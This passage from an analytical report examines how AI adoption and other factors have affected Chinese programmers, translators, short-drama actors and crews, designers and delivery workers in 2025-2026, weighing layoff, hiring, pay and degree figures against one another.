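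The claim about what caused the cuts grew stronger as the number was repeated. IANS attributed them to AI adoption and corporate restructuring. *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption*, an entry in the AI incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls them "a direct consequence of AI adoption". The entry is marked as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The number appears in three places, but all three trace back to one source, so they do not corroborate each other.

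### AI among the other reasons

Chen writes that Chinese companies often call layoffs *youhua*, or "optimisation". The word is used whether an AI agent has taken over a team's work or the team's product has failed, so it is hard to tell from the word alone why people were laid off.

Baidu began layoffs in November 2025, after its quarterly advertising revenue fell 18% from a year earlier. The cuts reportedly reached 20 to 30% in some departments outside its main business. Asia Times reported that Lenovo's data-centre division dismissed about 270 people from its software, firmware and operating-system teams in the same weeks. The division had lost about 118 million dollars in six months. Lenovo was also expanding a research centre in Bangalore, where labour costs are lower, so these programmers faced at least as much competition from programmers in India as from software.

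The downsizing also began before agents could do much of a programmer's work. Alibaba lost 50,000 employees between March 2022 and March 2024. On 1 August 2025, Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Spook a Generation of Workers With Job Cuts* (2025) described a wave of cuts for "cost reduction and efficiency" that began before the State Council issued Document No. 11 later that month.

A company can cut jobs to free up money for AI, even if AI does none of the work those employees did. Ren attributes the 2026 layoffs to three causes, which are new AI businesses' need for cash, efficiency gains from AI, and old businesses that have stopped growing. Many of the people who had to leave couldn't say which mattered most.

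Alibaba's accounts suggest that the need for cash doesn't fully explain the layoffs. The company spent 67.7 billion yuan on capital investment in the June quarter of 2026, when 44.7 billion yuan more flowed out than came in. Dismissing 10,000 programmers who each earned 25,000 yuan a month, as Lin did at Ctrip, would save Alibaba 3 billion yuan a year before bonuses and social insurance, less than a twentieth of its investment in that quarter. It invested another 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, up 60% from a year earlier, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. Layoffs could pay for only a small part of this, though the savings may matter more to a division that has to balance its own budget.

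The best evidence that agents themselves cause job losses is the pattern Ren found in 2026. Front-end and test developers were hurt first, and companies merged those jobs with others at the same time. If companies were cutting jobs purely for lack of money, they would more likely cut programmers on their weakest products, whatever kind of code those programmers wrote. But Lin worked on hotel bookings, Ctrip's most profitable business.

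Expectations about AI may have contributed to layoffs as much as measured savings did. Some middle managers at Meituan proposed more layoffs than their targets required, because a smaller team that used more AI made them look good. A department at Alibaba ranked its engineers by how many tokens they had used (the units of text in which companies measure AI use) and publicly praised the winner, who had used 17 billion in a month. Token use doesn't measure how much work AI saves, and the next month's ranking never appeared. The engineer suspected that the boss had noticed how unreliable the measure was.

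These cases show little sign of the AI Plus initiative, and none of the programmers mentions a subsidy or an official target. Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, told senior managers in March that AI agents had shaken him more than ChatGPT and would greatly change how companies organise work. He could have reached that view without Document No. 11. In the United States, Meta announced 8,000 layoffs in May, and Amazon had earlier cut 16,000 office jobs to put the savings into AI. The campaign may have made it easier for Chinese executives to justify similar decisions, but most of the Chinese cuts would probably have happened anyway.

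### Why job postings rose

Employers were advertising for more programmers even as programmers were losing their jobs. Kanzhun, the company behind the recruitment platform Boss Zhipin, reported 10.9% more active postings for software engineers in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier. In *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026), Caixin took this as a sign that AI's effect on the labour market may be more gradual than many people fear. Kanzhun earns its money from employers who are hiring, so it has an interest in reporting strong demand, but its data cover a great many advertisements.

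Timing explains part of the contradiction. Kanzhun's count stops in April, but Lin, Cang and Li all learned in May that they had to leave, and the usual last working day fell between late June and mid-July. The count therefore can't show how that wave of job cuts affected demand. Timing doesn't fully explain the contradiction, however, because Baidu had already made cuts in late 2025 and Chen's sources describe months of quiet cuts. Several other explanations could apply at once, and each would need different data to test.

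- Turnover: a company can dismiss 100 programmers and advertise for 90 others in the same year. Alibaba's rising headcount fits this. Companies would have to publish hires and departures separately, which net headcounts don't do.
- A different mix of skills: an employer drops a front-end developer and looks for someone who can build agents. Both may count as software engineers. Kanzhun's revenue from AI-related postings more than doubled in the first quarter, which points this way. The text of the advertisements would show what employers now ask for.
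- Smaller employers: one giant cuts 50 jobs and 50 small firms advertise one each. A former ByteDance product manager, now at a start-up, told Ren that his team can make a product demo in three hours and test an idea within a week. If software is that cheap to build, more small companies may try. Postings broken down by size of employer would test this.
- A low base: if postings fall from 100 to 60 and then rise by 10.9%, they reach 66.5, a third below where they started. A series that went back to 2021 would show whether 2025 was such a low point.
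- More employers on the platform: Boss Zhipin had 5.7% more monthly users than a year earlier, and some of the extra postings may come from companies that used to advertise elsewhere. A count limited to employers present in both years would remove this effect.

Even a complete set of job postings would not show whether anyone was hired. Records that follow individual programmers would be better, and the authorities already hold much of the necessary data. According to Alibaba's annual report, its Chinese subsidiaries must pay social security contributions to local authorities every month. Such payments show when a person leaves one employer and how soon another starts contributing. If most front-end developers who left their jobs in June 2026 were working in software again by December, the departures would mainly be turnover. If they had moved to small companies or stopped appearing in the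 records, the total number of postings would have hidden a real loss.

For now, the Boss Zhipin figure is good evidence against a general collapse in demand for programmers before May 2026, but only weak evidence that any particular programmer could find another job.

### Age and pay

Reports about the layoffs often feature people over 35. IANS's *AI disruption leaves China’s software workers facing layoffs, job insecurity* (2026), again relying on the Daily Mirror, calls workers in their thirties and forties particularly vulnerable and mentions a 45-year-old who lost a job at Alibaba after 22 years. IANS's 8 August report cites a 35-year-old whom ByteDance had laid off. But IANS gives no layoff rates by age, and Li and Lin had both started work only a year or so earlier. Caixin reported in August 2025 that the giants were pushing out "seasoned employees", so if older programmers do fare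 worse, the trend began before the 2026 wave.

Severance and salaries help explain why companies might lay off both their least and most experienced programmers. In late 2025 Baidu reportedly offered three months' pay plus one month's pay for each year of service, so a programmer with one year of service would get four months' pay and one with 15 years would get 18. Lin's salary was 25,000 yuan a month. Asia Times reports that a senior specialist at grade P8 has a base salary of 750,000 to over 1.18 million yuan a year, or at least 62,500 a month.

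| | Junior, 1 year of service | Senior, 15 years of service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly salary | 25,000 yuan | 62,500 yuan |
| Severance | 100,000 yuan | 1,125,000 yuan |
| Net saving after 1 year | 200,000 yuan | −375,000 yuan |
| Net saving after 3 years | 800,000 yuan | 1,125,000 yuan |

This calculation leaves out bonuses, social insurance and any legal cap on severance. A company that has to save money within the year saves more by dismissing the junior, but after a little over two years, dismissing the senior has saved more. Both results hold without AI, though an AI agent that lets the remaining staff do the work makes either dismissal more attractive.

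The same Asia Times commentator says a P8 costs about as much as three AI engineers. An AI engineer would then cost roughly 250,000 to 390,000 yuan a year, a range that includes the 300,000 yuan Lin earned in his first job. At those rates, much of the saving comes from hiring people with less experience.

These figures don't show whether programmers' pay rose or fell in 2026, though pay for particular skills may have fallen. Before the roles merged, front-end developers earned more than testers but less than back-end and algorithm engineers. Front-end developers who have to retrain now compete with people who have years of experience in the better-paid work.

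The gap between jobs can be expensive. One programmer in the Daily Mirror's report, who has a master's degree from a leading university, has been out of work for six months and has a mortgage of 2,400 dollars. If that is the monthly payment, it is about 16,500 yuan, two-thirds of what Lin earned before tax.

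## Translators

Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, has extra work training a translation model, though he says pay in the trade has fallen by more than half over the years. Chan and Fu don't give rates or a starting year, so part of that fall may have happened before today's language models existed.

Chan and Fu don't describe Du's tasks either. People who do this kind of work usually write sample translations, correct the model's output or pick the better of two versions, and the developer uses the results to adjust the model. Suppose the model mistranslates 200 of every 1,000 sentences in medical leaflets. A translator who corrects them produces 200 useful examples. Once training has cut the errors to 20, the translator has to read about 50 sentences to find one mistake, and the developer will soon stop paying for corrections to medical leaflets. It may then hire someone else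 to work on court judgments or Thai.

The field can therefore keep growing while each translator's part in it ends. According to the Translators Association of China's 2026 industry report, summarised in Xinhua's *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”* (2026), buyers and sellers of translation both expect AI translation training to be among the strongest fields of the next five years.

### From translating to correcting

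An agency used to send a translator the original document. The translator looked up the technical terms, wrote a translation and revised it, and the agency paid a rate per thousand characters. Now the agency often runs the document through a model first. The translator compares the model's draft with the original sentence by sentence, corrects mistranslations, checks names and numbers, and smooths the style. This work, called post-editing, pays a lower rate.

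Dingding Mao (2026) interviewed four translators about the change in *年轻译员的窄路*. One, Pan Ting, translates patents as a sideline. From 2024, the agencies she worked for cut their rates by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters at a time and stopped paying for repeated passages. Pan says editing machine translations takes as much work as translating from scratch. That is plausible for patents, because a fluent draft can hide a wrong term, and the translator has to read the original closely to find it.

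Machines complete nearly 30% of translation jobs without a human translator, and about 40% go through post-editing. Peng Tianyang, who heads the translation school at Beijing International Studies University, cited these figures from the association's report (Fan, 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*). The 30% overstates displacement, because nobody would have paid a human to translate some of these texts. Chinese online novels, for example, grow by ten million characters a day. At 100 yuan per thousand characters, human translation into a single language would cost a million yuan a day.

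### What a day's work earns

Dingding Mao's interviewees remember beginners earning 80 to 120 yuan per thousand characters in 2019. Offers of 30 to 40 yuan for simple texts are now common. Anna, who owns a translation company, used to get 350 to 500 yuan from direct clients for demanding work, but most will now pay 150 to 200 yuan or less. Rates have fallen by 43 to 75%, depending on which ends of these ranges one compares, so Du's "more than half" is credible.

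Beginners' rates had not been falling before that. Anna started in 2011 at 70 yuan for translating into Chinese and 90 for translating into English, slightly less than beginners got in 2019. These figures come from a few people's recollections and aren't adjusted for inflation, but they suggest that the steep drop came after 2019, although more and more people had been entering the trade for years.

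A translator paid a lower rate can still earn as much by getting through more text. The table uses a hypothetical translator who used to translate 3,000 characters a day at 100 yuan per thousand and now gets 40 yuan per thousand for post-editing.

| Work | Characters a day | Rate per thousand | Income a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating from scratch | 3,000 | 100 yuan | 300 yuan |
| Post-editing, no faster | 3,000 | 40 yuan | 120 yuan |
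| Post-editing, twice as fast | 6,000 | 40 yuan | 240 yuan |
| Post-editing, 2.5 times as fast | 7,500 | 40 yuan | 300 yuan |
| Post-editing, three times as fast | 9,000 | 40 yuan | 360 yuan |

When the rate falls from 100 to 40 yuan per thousand characters, a translator must produce 2.5 times as much to earn the same income. If the agency also refuses to pay for repeated passages, and these make up a tenth of the text, the 7,500 characters earn 270 yuan instead of 300. If Pan is right that post-editing saves no time, the day's income falls by 60%.

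Ten translators who each translated 3,000 characters a day completed 30,000 in total. At 7,500 each, four can do the same work. Unless clients order two and a half times as much text, some of the ten will have days without work, which the table doesn't include.

Rates can also fall before the technology justifies it. Pan says AI doesn't necessarily work, but clients use it to argue for a lower price. A translator with few other offers may have to accept, even if the machine draft saves little time.

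Translators with experience and their own clients have done much better. Anna charges direct clients 8,000 yuan for a day of high-level interpreting, up from 3,500 some years ago. Xia Tian, who works in compliance at a drug company, translates on the side for at least 250 yuan per thousand characters and earns 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year from it. Newcomers struggle to follow them because clients now ask for five or ten years of experience, and the small events where interpreters once practised pay only 300 to 500 yuan a day. Xinhua's summary also describes a marked effect on junior posts. AI therefore affects beginners mainly by slowing hiring.

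### What the industry figures leave out

The association's annual figures show a much milder decline than the translators describe. *China sees translation market reach 68.64b yuan in 2023* (Zou, 2024) reports that the industry's output grew 5.6% that year. Output reached 70.8 billion yuan in 2024, according to TalkingChina (2025), a translation company that helped write that year's report. In 2025 output fell about 1%, to 70.12 billion yuan, while the number of people working in translation rose 0.9%, to 6.867 million.

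Output per person was about 10,200 yuan in 2025. Few people could live on that, so the headcount must include many people who translate only occasionally or as part of another job. Beijing Review (2026) instead gives figures for the language services industry, which had 2.07 million workers and output of 248 billion yuan in 2024, or about 120,000 yuan per worker. Neither per-person figure measures pay, and the gap between them shows how much output per person depends on who is counted.

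Output could hold steady while translators' rates halve if clients order more text, agencies keep part of the savings, or other services grow. Peng adds that the official count omits technology companies that sell AI translation, so the real market may not have shrunk. Even so, translators would gain little, because little of what clients pay for software reaches them.

AI is only one of the things that have hurt the trade. The pandemic stopped most international meetings in 2020, and annual income at Anna's company fell from 700,000–800,000 yuan to 300,000–400,000. Foreign companies then scaled back in China, so the meetings didn't fully return in 2023. Anna estimates that AI has cut interpreting orders by at least 20%, but her company's income has recovered to 600,000–700,000 yuan since 2023. The pandemic did more damage than AI to this one company, which has largely given up cheap written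 work.

### Recruitment falls and recovers

Employers' demand for translators fell sharply in 2024 but had begun to recover by 2026, according to Li Qiang, a vice-president of the recruitment platform Zhaopin, whom Sangdan Baimu and Tang quote in *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*. Li attributes the recovery to companies now wanting someone who can translate, negotiate, look after visiting clients and handle cultural differences, and describes this as "merging several positions into one".

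Jobs can be lost even during a recovery of this kind. Suppose an exporter used to employ a translator and a sales assistant, and now advertises for one person to do both jobs. The number of advertisements for translators is unchanged, but there is one job fewer, and a person who can only translate won't get the remaining one. Li also gives no numbers, so demand may still be well below its old level.

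Other evidence supports the shift in what employers want. Private companies have overtaken the government as the translation industry's biggest customers and provided 30.7% of its revenue in 2025, partly because more Chinese firms are expanding abroad. Jia (2026), in *人工智能来袭，外语类高校的“危”与“机”*, reports that companies such as the camera maker Hikvision urgently want staff who know a less common language, the country where people speak it, and the industry. Jia is president of Zhejiang International Studies University and has a stake in this demand, but concedes that companies need fewer people whose only skill is the language.

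### Fewer language degrees

Chan and Fu write that foreign-language degrees have fallen out of favour as AI translation has spread, but universities were cutting them well before that. Ministry of Education records show that 109 universities dropped foreign-language majors between 2018 and 2022, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese foreign language majors face uncertain future as AI replaces basic skills* (2025). Japanese was dropped by 26 universities, English by 21 and Korean by 10. ChatGPT can't have caused these cuts, because OpenAI released it only at the end of November 2022, although older translation software may have put some students off.

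The cuts continued after 2022:

- The University of Science and Technology of China dropped its English major in 2023.
- The University of Jinan stopped admitting students to nine majors in 2024, Korean and German among them.
- Beijing Language and Culture University closed seven translation tracks to new master's students for 2025, as Xiangshu Laboratory (2026), in *第一批“天坑”专业，换身马甲回来了*, reports.
- Southeast University plans to end admissions to its master's programmes in Russian and Spanish language and literature in 2026.

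Universities closed or suspended 12,200 undergraduate programmes and opened 10,200 in all subjects combined from 2021 to 2025, according to ministry figures in Chen Hongping's *大学专业调整不是简单的“加减法”* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese universities cut 12,000 obsolete degrees to embrace AI* lists foreign languages among the fields that lost the most, but gives no separate number for them.

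Another popular but doubtful figure comes from Kang (2025), who writes in *Universities right to reduce foreign language seats, start new majors* that over 100 universities closed or merged their language colleges in about five years. The figure is suspiciously close to the ministry's count of 109 universities that dropped a major, which is a much smaller step. Some mergers have happened, however. Wuhan Textile University recently combined its language and media colleges, and Ma Liang (2026), in *AI来了，不止外语专业会消失*, lists six other institutions that have merged or reorganised their language colleges. A merged college may still teach the same languages.

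Kang's main explanation is that fewer students take language degrees. About fifteen years ago, more than 300,000 students were studying for one, too many for the available teaching and translation jobs, and educated people in other professions now speak better English. Wu Peng, a dean at Jiangsu University, adds the government's "double reduction" policy, which cut jobs in private English tutoring for schoolchildren. Wu also blames AI and says the number of students asking about the English major has been falling since 2022.

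Job prospects for language graduates had worsened by 2023. The education consultancy MyCOS found that the share going into translation and localisation fell from 15% in 2010 to 8% in 2023, Asia News Network reports. The share going into international trade and business fell from 28% to 18%. Most language graduates never became translators, so even if machines took over all translation, that would explain only part of their difficulties.

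MyCOS is also the source of two conflicting employment rates for 2023 language graduates. Asia News Network gives 76.8%, which is 5.6 points below the average for all graduates, while *这是今年跌得最惨的专业* (Ma Jiangbo, 2026) gives 84.5%, which is 1.9 points below. These figures imply overall averages of 82.4% and 86.4%, so the two rates probably use different definitions or cover different graduating classes. Both rates put language graduates below average before AI could have had much effect on their job search.

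### How much the campaign can explain

Most of this decline came before the State Council issued Document No. 11 in August 2025. The first degree closures had come seven years earlier, agencies had been cutting rates since 2024, and recruitment had fallen sharply more than a year before, so the AI Plus initiative can't have caused any of these. Recruitment began to recover in the period when the initiative could have had an effect. This recovery doesn't show that the campaign helped translators, because demand might have recovered faster without it, but it gives no sign of a new wave of losses.

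The trade is also shrinking in places without such a campaign. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, one of the world's leading schools for translators, announced in 2025 that it would close its on-campus graduate programmes. It had financial problems and too few students, according to Xiangshu Laboratory, and many people in the trade also blame AI.

Local governments may have had more influence. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have offered money and projects for language models and for multilingual corpora, the collections of texts used to train them. Somebody has to check those texts, so the subsidies could pay for work like Du's while speeding up the replacement of other translators. Xinhua gives no amounts and doesn't connect the subsidies to Document No. 11. The only official programme the four translators mention is a state-backed fund for publishing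 Chinese scholarship abroad, which has given Xia Tian well-paid work.

The government's influence on degrees is easier to trace, but it too began before AI Plus. In February 2023 five ministries issued a plan to restructure university programmes around national strategy and regional needs. By July 2024 Shanghai International Studies University had set up a group to plan new programmes in response to translation apps, Times Higher Education reported. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for exceptionally fast expansion of degrees in AI and other emerging fields. Universities adjusted more than 10% of their programmes in 2026, the highest share so far.

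Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, sees a risk that China will overcorrect and undervalue some fields before their long-term importance is clear, according to the Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Speaks with Rest of World about Chinese Universities*. Languages may be one of those fields. Wu puts the shortage of people who speak English and another language, such as Russian or Arabic, at more than 500,000, yet universities are closing Russian programmes, among others.

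## Scriptwriters, actors, editors, designers and customer service staff

Short dramas are series made for phones, with episodes of a minute or two. The steepest fall that Chan and Fu report is in live-action short dramas, about 75% from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

### How a short drama is made

A production company gets a script, often from the platform that will show the series. It hires actors and a crew, rents locations and costumes, films for a few days and edits the footage. Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster* follows a shoot in July 2026 in Zhengzhou, one of the industry's main centres. The director, Li Jun, had three days and about 200,000 yuan to film a series of around 100 minutes. In 2025, a similar series took seven or eight days and cost about 300,000 yuan.

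Li still had a core crew of about 30, but around ten stunt and special-effects jobs had gone because the company had dropped those scenes or used AI to make them. In the opening scene, the hero falls from the sky. A year earlier, Li would have spent at least half a day filming an actor on wires. This time the actor lay face down on a stone table in front of a green screen, and the clouds were added with AI. The shot took less than half an hour and saved about 10,000 yuan.

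Other companies have stopped filming altogether. Their staff describe each shot to a video model, generate several versions, pick the best and edit them together. They no longer need acting, camera work, lighting, make-up or sets. Wu Qiang, who runs a production company in Xi'an, told Ma Jichao (*China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI*, 2026) that an 80-episode series used to cost over 400,000 yuan, including more than 300,000 for actors. With AI it costs just over 100,000, a saving roughly equal to what the actors were paid.

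ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released the video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, priced at around 1 yuan per second of footage. At that price, generating a 100-minute series would cost 6,000 yuan if every clip were usable and 30,000 yuan if only one in five were. Huxiu's *郑州与横店之间* (2026) gives a similar figure of 25,000 to 30,000 yuan for early AI productions. By April, people in the industry put the usable share above 90%, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). At that rate, the series would cost less than 6,700 yuan.

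Some companies did not find AI that cheap. China National Radio's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026) reports that several tried it, had to generate shots repeatedly and disliked the characters' stiff expressions, so they went back to filming 90% of the content of their new series.

### What the 75% counts

The Chinese news item *一季度AI短剧占比超95%* (Shandian News, 20 June 2026) gives the same 75% figure as Chan and Fu, also without naming a source, but applies it to live-action shoots that started filming. The technology blog KOCPC later linked the figure to shoots in Hengdian, a film town in Zhejiang province. The 75% therefore probably covers shoots in Hengdian alone, although Chan and Fu's wording suggests it covers series across the country.

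National release figures also make the broader reading very unlikely. The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted about 128,000 short dramas released in the first quarter of 2026, Xinmin Weekly (2026) reports. AI made about 122,000 of them, which leaves about 6,000 live-action series. If that were a 75% fall, companies would have released 24,000 live-action series in the first quarter of 2025. But the association expected only about 40,000 vertical dramas in all of 2025, according to an earlier issue of Xinmin Weekly. An average quarter that year therefore had at most 10,000 live-action releases, and the first quarter of 2026 was perhaps 40% below that.

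Filming fell more than releases did because companies were still releasing series they had shot months before. The available measures differ a good deal. Those in the table come from KOCPC, Sina Finance's *杨紫吐槽“横店坏马多”* (2026) and Yicai's *AI冲击下的横店* (2026).

| What it counts | Period | Change | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoots started in Hengdian | First quarter of 2026, against a year earlier | −75% | KOCPC |
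| Crews filming short dramas in Hengdian | August 2025 to May 2026 | 150 to 33 (−78%) | Sina Finance |
| Short-drama crews in Hengdian, one director's estimate | 2026 against 2025 | −60 to −70% | Yicai |
| New live-action titles showing on Douyin, the Chinese TikTok | February to June 2026 | 5,161 to somewhat over 1,000 | Yicai, from DataEye |

A 75% fall looks too high even for Hengdian. The town counted 4,016 new short-drama shoots in 2025, or about 1,000 a quarter, so a 75% fall would leave about 250 in the first quarter of 2026. But Hengdian had received 1,499 crews by the end of May, so about 1,250 would have had to arrive in April and May. That is about 625 a month, nearly twice the 2025 average, yet Sina Finance's reporters found two-thirds of the sets they visited that spring empty. The two counts may use different definitions. The director's estimate of 60 to 70% is safer.

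AI's share of releases, over 95%, is a poor measure of lost work because most of the AI series would never have been made with live actors. If companies had kept releasing 10,000 live-action series a quarter and added 122,000 AI ones, AI's share would have been 92% even if no actor had lost a role. Few of the AI series find an audience. An executive at the technology company Kunlun Tech counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 short dramas released in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026).

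Live-action work has since recovered somewhat. Sixth Tone, citing the association, reports that AI's share fell to 64% in the second quarter. That figure can't cover the same set of titles as the 95%. ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) cites government figures of about 1,600 new AI series a day in the first half of the year, which implies about 168,000 in the second quarter. If those were 64% of the total, there would have been over 90,000 live-action series in three months, more than twice as many as in all of 2025.

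### Actors and crews

Luo Haoyu, an actor who often works with Li, spent up to 28 days a month on set during the boom. In the three months after the Spring Festival in February 2026, he worked 20 days in total, and his monthly income fell from about 20,000 yuan to 5,000. By July, average pay had also fallen by over 50% for leading actors and over 80% for mid-tier actors, according to state television figures in Chen Xi (2026), *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*. Extras earned under 100 yuan a day.

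Many actors now play characters at tourist attractions. Xu Peng made nearly ten short dramas between July 2025 and the Spring Festival, and expected to make two more after it. The production company then laid off staff, cancelled most of its live-action projects and turned several scripts into AI productions. Xu has since been selling vegetables at markets near his home town, Xinmin Weekly reports. Some actors sell companies permanent rights to their likeness for 100 to 1,500 yuan, according to China National Radio. The lower end of that range is about one day's pay for an extra.

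Zhoutu Culture, the company behind Li's series, cut its full-time staff from over 500 to about 200 and opened an AI studio with 50 people. About ten directors around Li could move to AI production for roughly 30% less pay. Eight accepted and Li refused. Xia Xue had already moved into AI video editing when her company gave up live action, but it still laid her off and hired cheaper, less experienced people, Sangdan Baimu and Tang report.

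The number of people this affects is uncertain. Zhang Dandan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* that short dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, for a total of 36.85 million working days. That averages about 53 days each and equals about 147,000 full-time jobs at 250 days a year. If half the work disappeared, the loss would equal about 74,000 full-time jobs. Much of that loss would not show up as layoffs, because actors without permanent jobs can lose days on set without being dismissed.

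### The platform stopped paying

Funding for micro-dramas changed in February too. ByteDance also owns Hongguo, the platform that financed much of the boom. In 2025 Hongguo paid production companies 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per series in advance, enough to cover the costs. In late February 2026 it cancelled these guarantees for mid-tier live-action producers. According to the AI-generated summary of Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026), it did so because an internal review had found the payments too broad, attracting new users was expensive, and Hongguo had set itself higher profit targets.

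The platform's revenue-share payments to producers also fell. Huxiu reports that a series with a popularity score of 50 million used to earn its makers 1 to 1.5 million yuan and now earns 400,000 to 600,000. Zhang Pengfei, a producer in Zhengzhou, told Huxiu that the cost of a live-action series had risen from 200,000 yuan in the early days to 1.2 or 1.5 million, with top actors charging 50,000 yuan a day. A producer who spent 1.2 million on a series with that score could once break even, but would now lose at least half. Some of these shoots would have stopped even without Seedance 2.0.

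But the number of series multiplied, whereas a lack of money alone would have reduced it. Wang Benzhi was about to start as a production manager when his new employer halted its live-action project and moved entirely to AI, Ma Jichao reports. AI probably also made it easier for Hongguo to cancel the guarantees, since the platform no longer needed film crews to supply it with series.

Cuts in advertising budgets could be another cause. Free series, which made up about two-thirds of the market in 2025, depend on advertisers, so platforms would have less money to pay producers. However, Caixin's summary mentions Hongguo's spending on attracting users but doesn't mention a loss of advertisers.

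New rules are an even less likely explanation, because many of them make AI production harder. Xinmin Weekly reports that nearly 70% of the AI series one company made in March and April failed review, some for violence and others because a generated character closely resembled a celebrity. The broadcasting regulator has since told platforms to have people review all content before release (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*). However, stricter compliance also slows filming, which hurts small companies used to finishing in a few days.

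In May 2026 the Shanghai government published *上海市加快推进人工智能赋能微短剧高质量发展的若干措施*, a set of subsidies issued expressly to carry out the AI Plus campaign. The city will help short-drama companies rent computing power and will pay up to 20% of the development cost of successful AI agents, capped at 10 million yuan. The subsidies may make the industry's collapse harder to reverse, but they can't have caused it, because it began three months earlier.

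Regulators have used other public money to support film crews, funding higher-quality productions in 11 provinces. In May, ByteDance promised 1.5 billion yuan for live action. ByteDance itself made the main decisions in February, for commercial reasons.

### Wang Zhicheng and the scriptwriters

Wang Zhicheng, 32, wrote for children's educational videos, so his work had little to do with the short-drama collapse. He resigned after about half of a group of 13 scriptwriters were laid off, and now has his own studio, which makes picture books.

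AI sometimes saved Wang time, but he told Chan and Fu that its scripts often felt strange. Episodes were repetitive and formulaic, and their level of factual detail varied widely. Uneven detail is a serious fault in a lesson. If a series explained thoroughly how a volcano erupts but barely mentioned why the moon changes shape, a child would learn little from the second episode, so someone has to find and fill such gaps.

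Wang's complaints are evidence that AI couldn't replace the whole team, but six writers who correct AI drafts might produce as much as 13 who write from scratch. Viewers may also be less demanding than writers. Oksana, an actress whose short-drama work has almost disappeared, told ChinaTechNews that the AI series are "truly good" and that she falls asleep listening to them.

### Editors, designers and customer service

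The best-known numbers for several other occupations come from the recruitment platform Zhaopin. Sangdan Baimu and Tang report that in the first quarter of 2026, demand for new staff on the platform fell 29% from a year earlier in editing, 23% in customer service and 21% in visual design. They also report that demand for roles that need skills with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, rose 73%. Zhaopin's vice-president Li Qiang had earlier described the same trend from platform data in Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026), published on 22 May. Zhaopin doesn't appear to have published the numbers of vacancies behind the percentages.

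Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the growth makes up for the losses. The following example applies Zhaopin's percentages to invented starting figures.

| Roles | Vacancies, first quarter of 2025 | Change | Vacancies, first quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing | 100,000 | −29% | 71,000 |
| Customer service | 200,000 | −23% | 154,000 |
| Visual design | 100,000 | −21% | 79,000 |
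| Large-language-model skills | 20,000 | +73% | 34,600 |
| Total | 420,000 | −19% | 338,600 |

The three shrinking groups lose 96,000 vacancies, and the growing one gains 14,600. At the same growth rate, the growing group would have needed about 131,500 vacancies at the start to offset the loss. Its gain may also be overstated, because an advertisement for a designer who can use a language model might count as a new AI role.

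Li Meng, a visual designer, lost her job at an internet healthcare company after eight years. Her experience suggests that employers have combined some of the missing vacancies into broader jobs. They now want one person for design, video editing, social media and AI image generation. They offer 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, compared with about 10,000 before, and expect a ten-day project to be finished in five. Employers have also merged translators' posts with others. According to China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026), AI-generated actors are also moving into advertising, which could reduce work for crews who film commercials.

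In customer service, the fall may reflect slower hiring. If a chatbot answers the simplest questions, a shop can leave vacancies unfilled without laying anyone off.

Managers can also overestimate what AI will do. Yang Ru, a publicist at a music distributor, told Sangdan Baimu and Tang that music streaming platforms dismissed the contractors who sorted their songs because the platforms believed AI could handle the work. The remaining employees had to take over the sorting, and questions that used to take five minutes to answer now take half a day.

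Many of the workers Sangdan Baimu and Tang describe see falling revenue and the weak economy as the main pressure, and AI as a way for companies to maintain output with fewer people. Editors and designers are especially exposed to advertising cuts because much of their work is promotional. A company that halves its marketing budget needs fewer posters and articles whether or not it uses AI, and Zhaopin's percentages would fall either way.

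## Delivery workers and drivers

Chan and Fu call delivery robots only "potentially threatening" to couriers, which is fair for people who carry meals to the door but understates what has happened to those who drive goods between depots and shops. Robovans, small driverless vans that carry goods on public roads, can now do most of these drivers' work. The situation is different again for drivers who carry passengers.

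| Job | What machines do in 2026 | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving goods between depots, markets and shops | Drive fixed routes | Load, unload, step in remotely when a van gets stuck |
| Parcel delivery to the door | Bring parcels from the depot to a point near the courier's round | Sort, climb stairs, hand parcels over, collect new ones |
| Food delivery | Carry some orders to relay points; fly some by drone | Pick up most meals and take them to the customer |
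| Carrying passengers | Drive the whole trip within permitted areas | Rescue stalled cars; drive everywhere else |

The difference lies mainly in how predictable the route is and who handles the cargo. A van can drive from the same depot to the same village four times a day, while a dinner order can start at any of hundreds of restaurants, end at any flat, and has to arrive hot. According to The Wire China, Meituan, the largest food delivery platform, tested vehicles for meal deliveries early on, but they couldn't cope with the changing routes and tight timing. KrASIA's *China races ahead in robovans even as autonomous delivery challenges remain* points out that robovans also can't sort parcels or leave them at a customer's door, and that motorbikes are quicker over the last stretch. Passengers get in and out by themselves, so a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, can replace a driver for the entire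 trip.

### Qingdao's driverless vans

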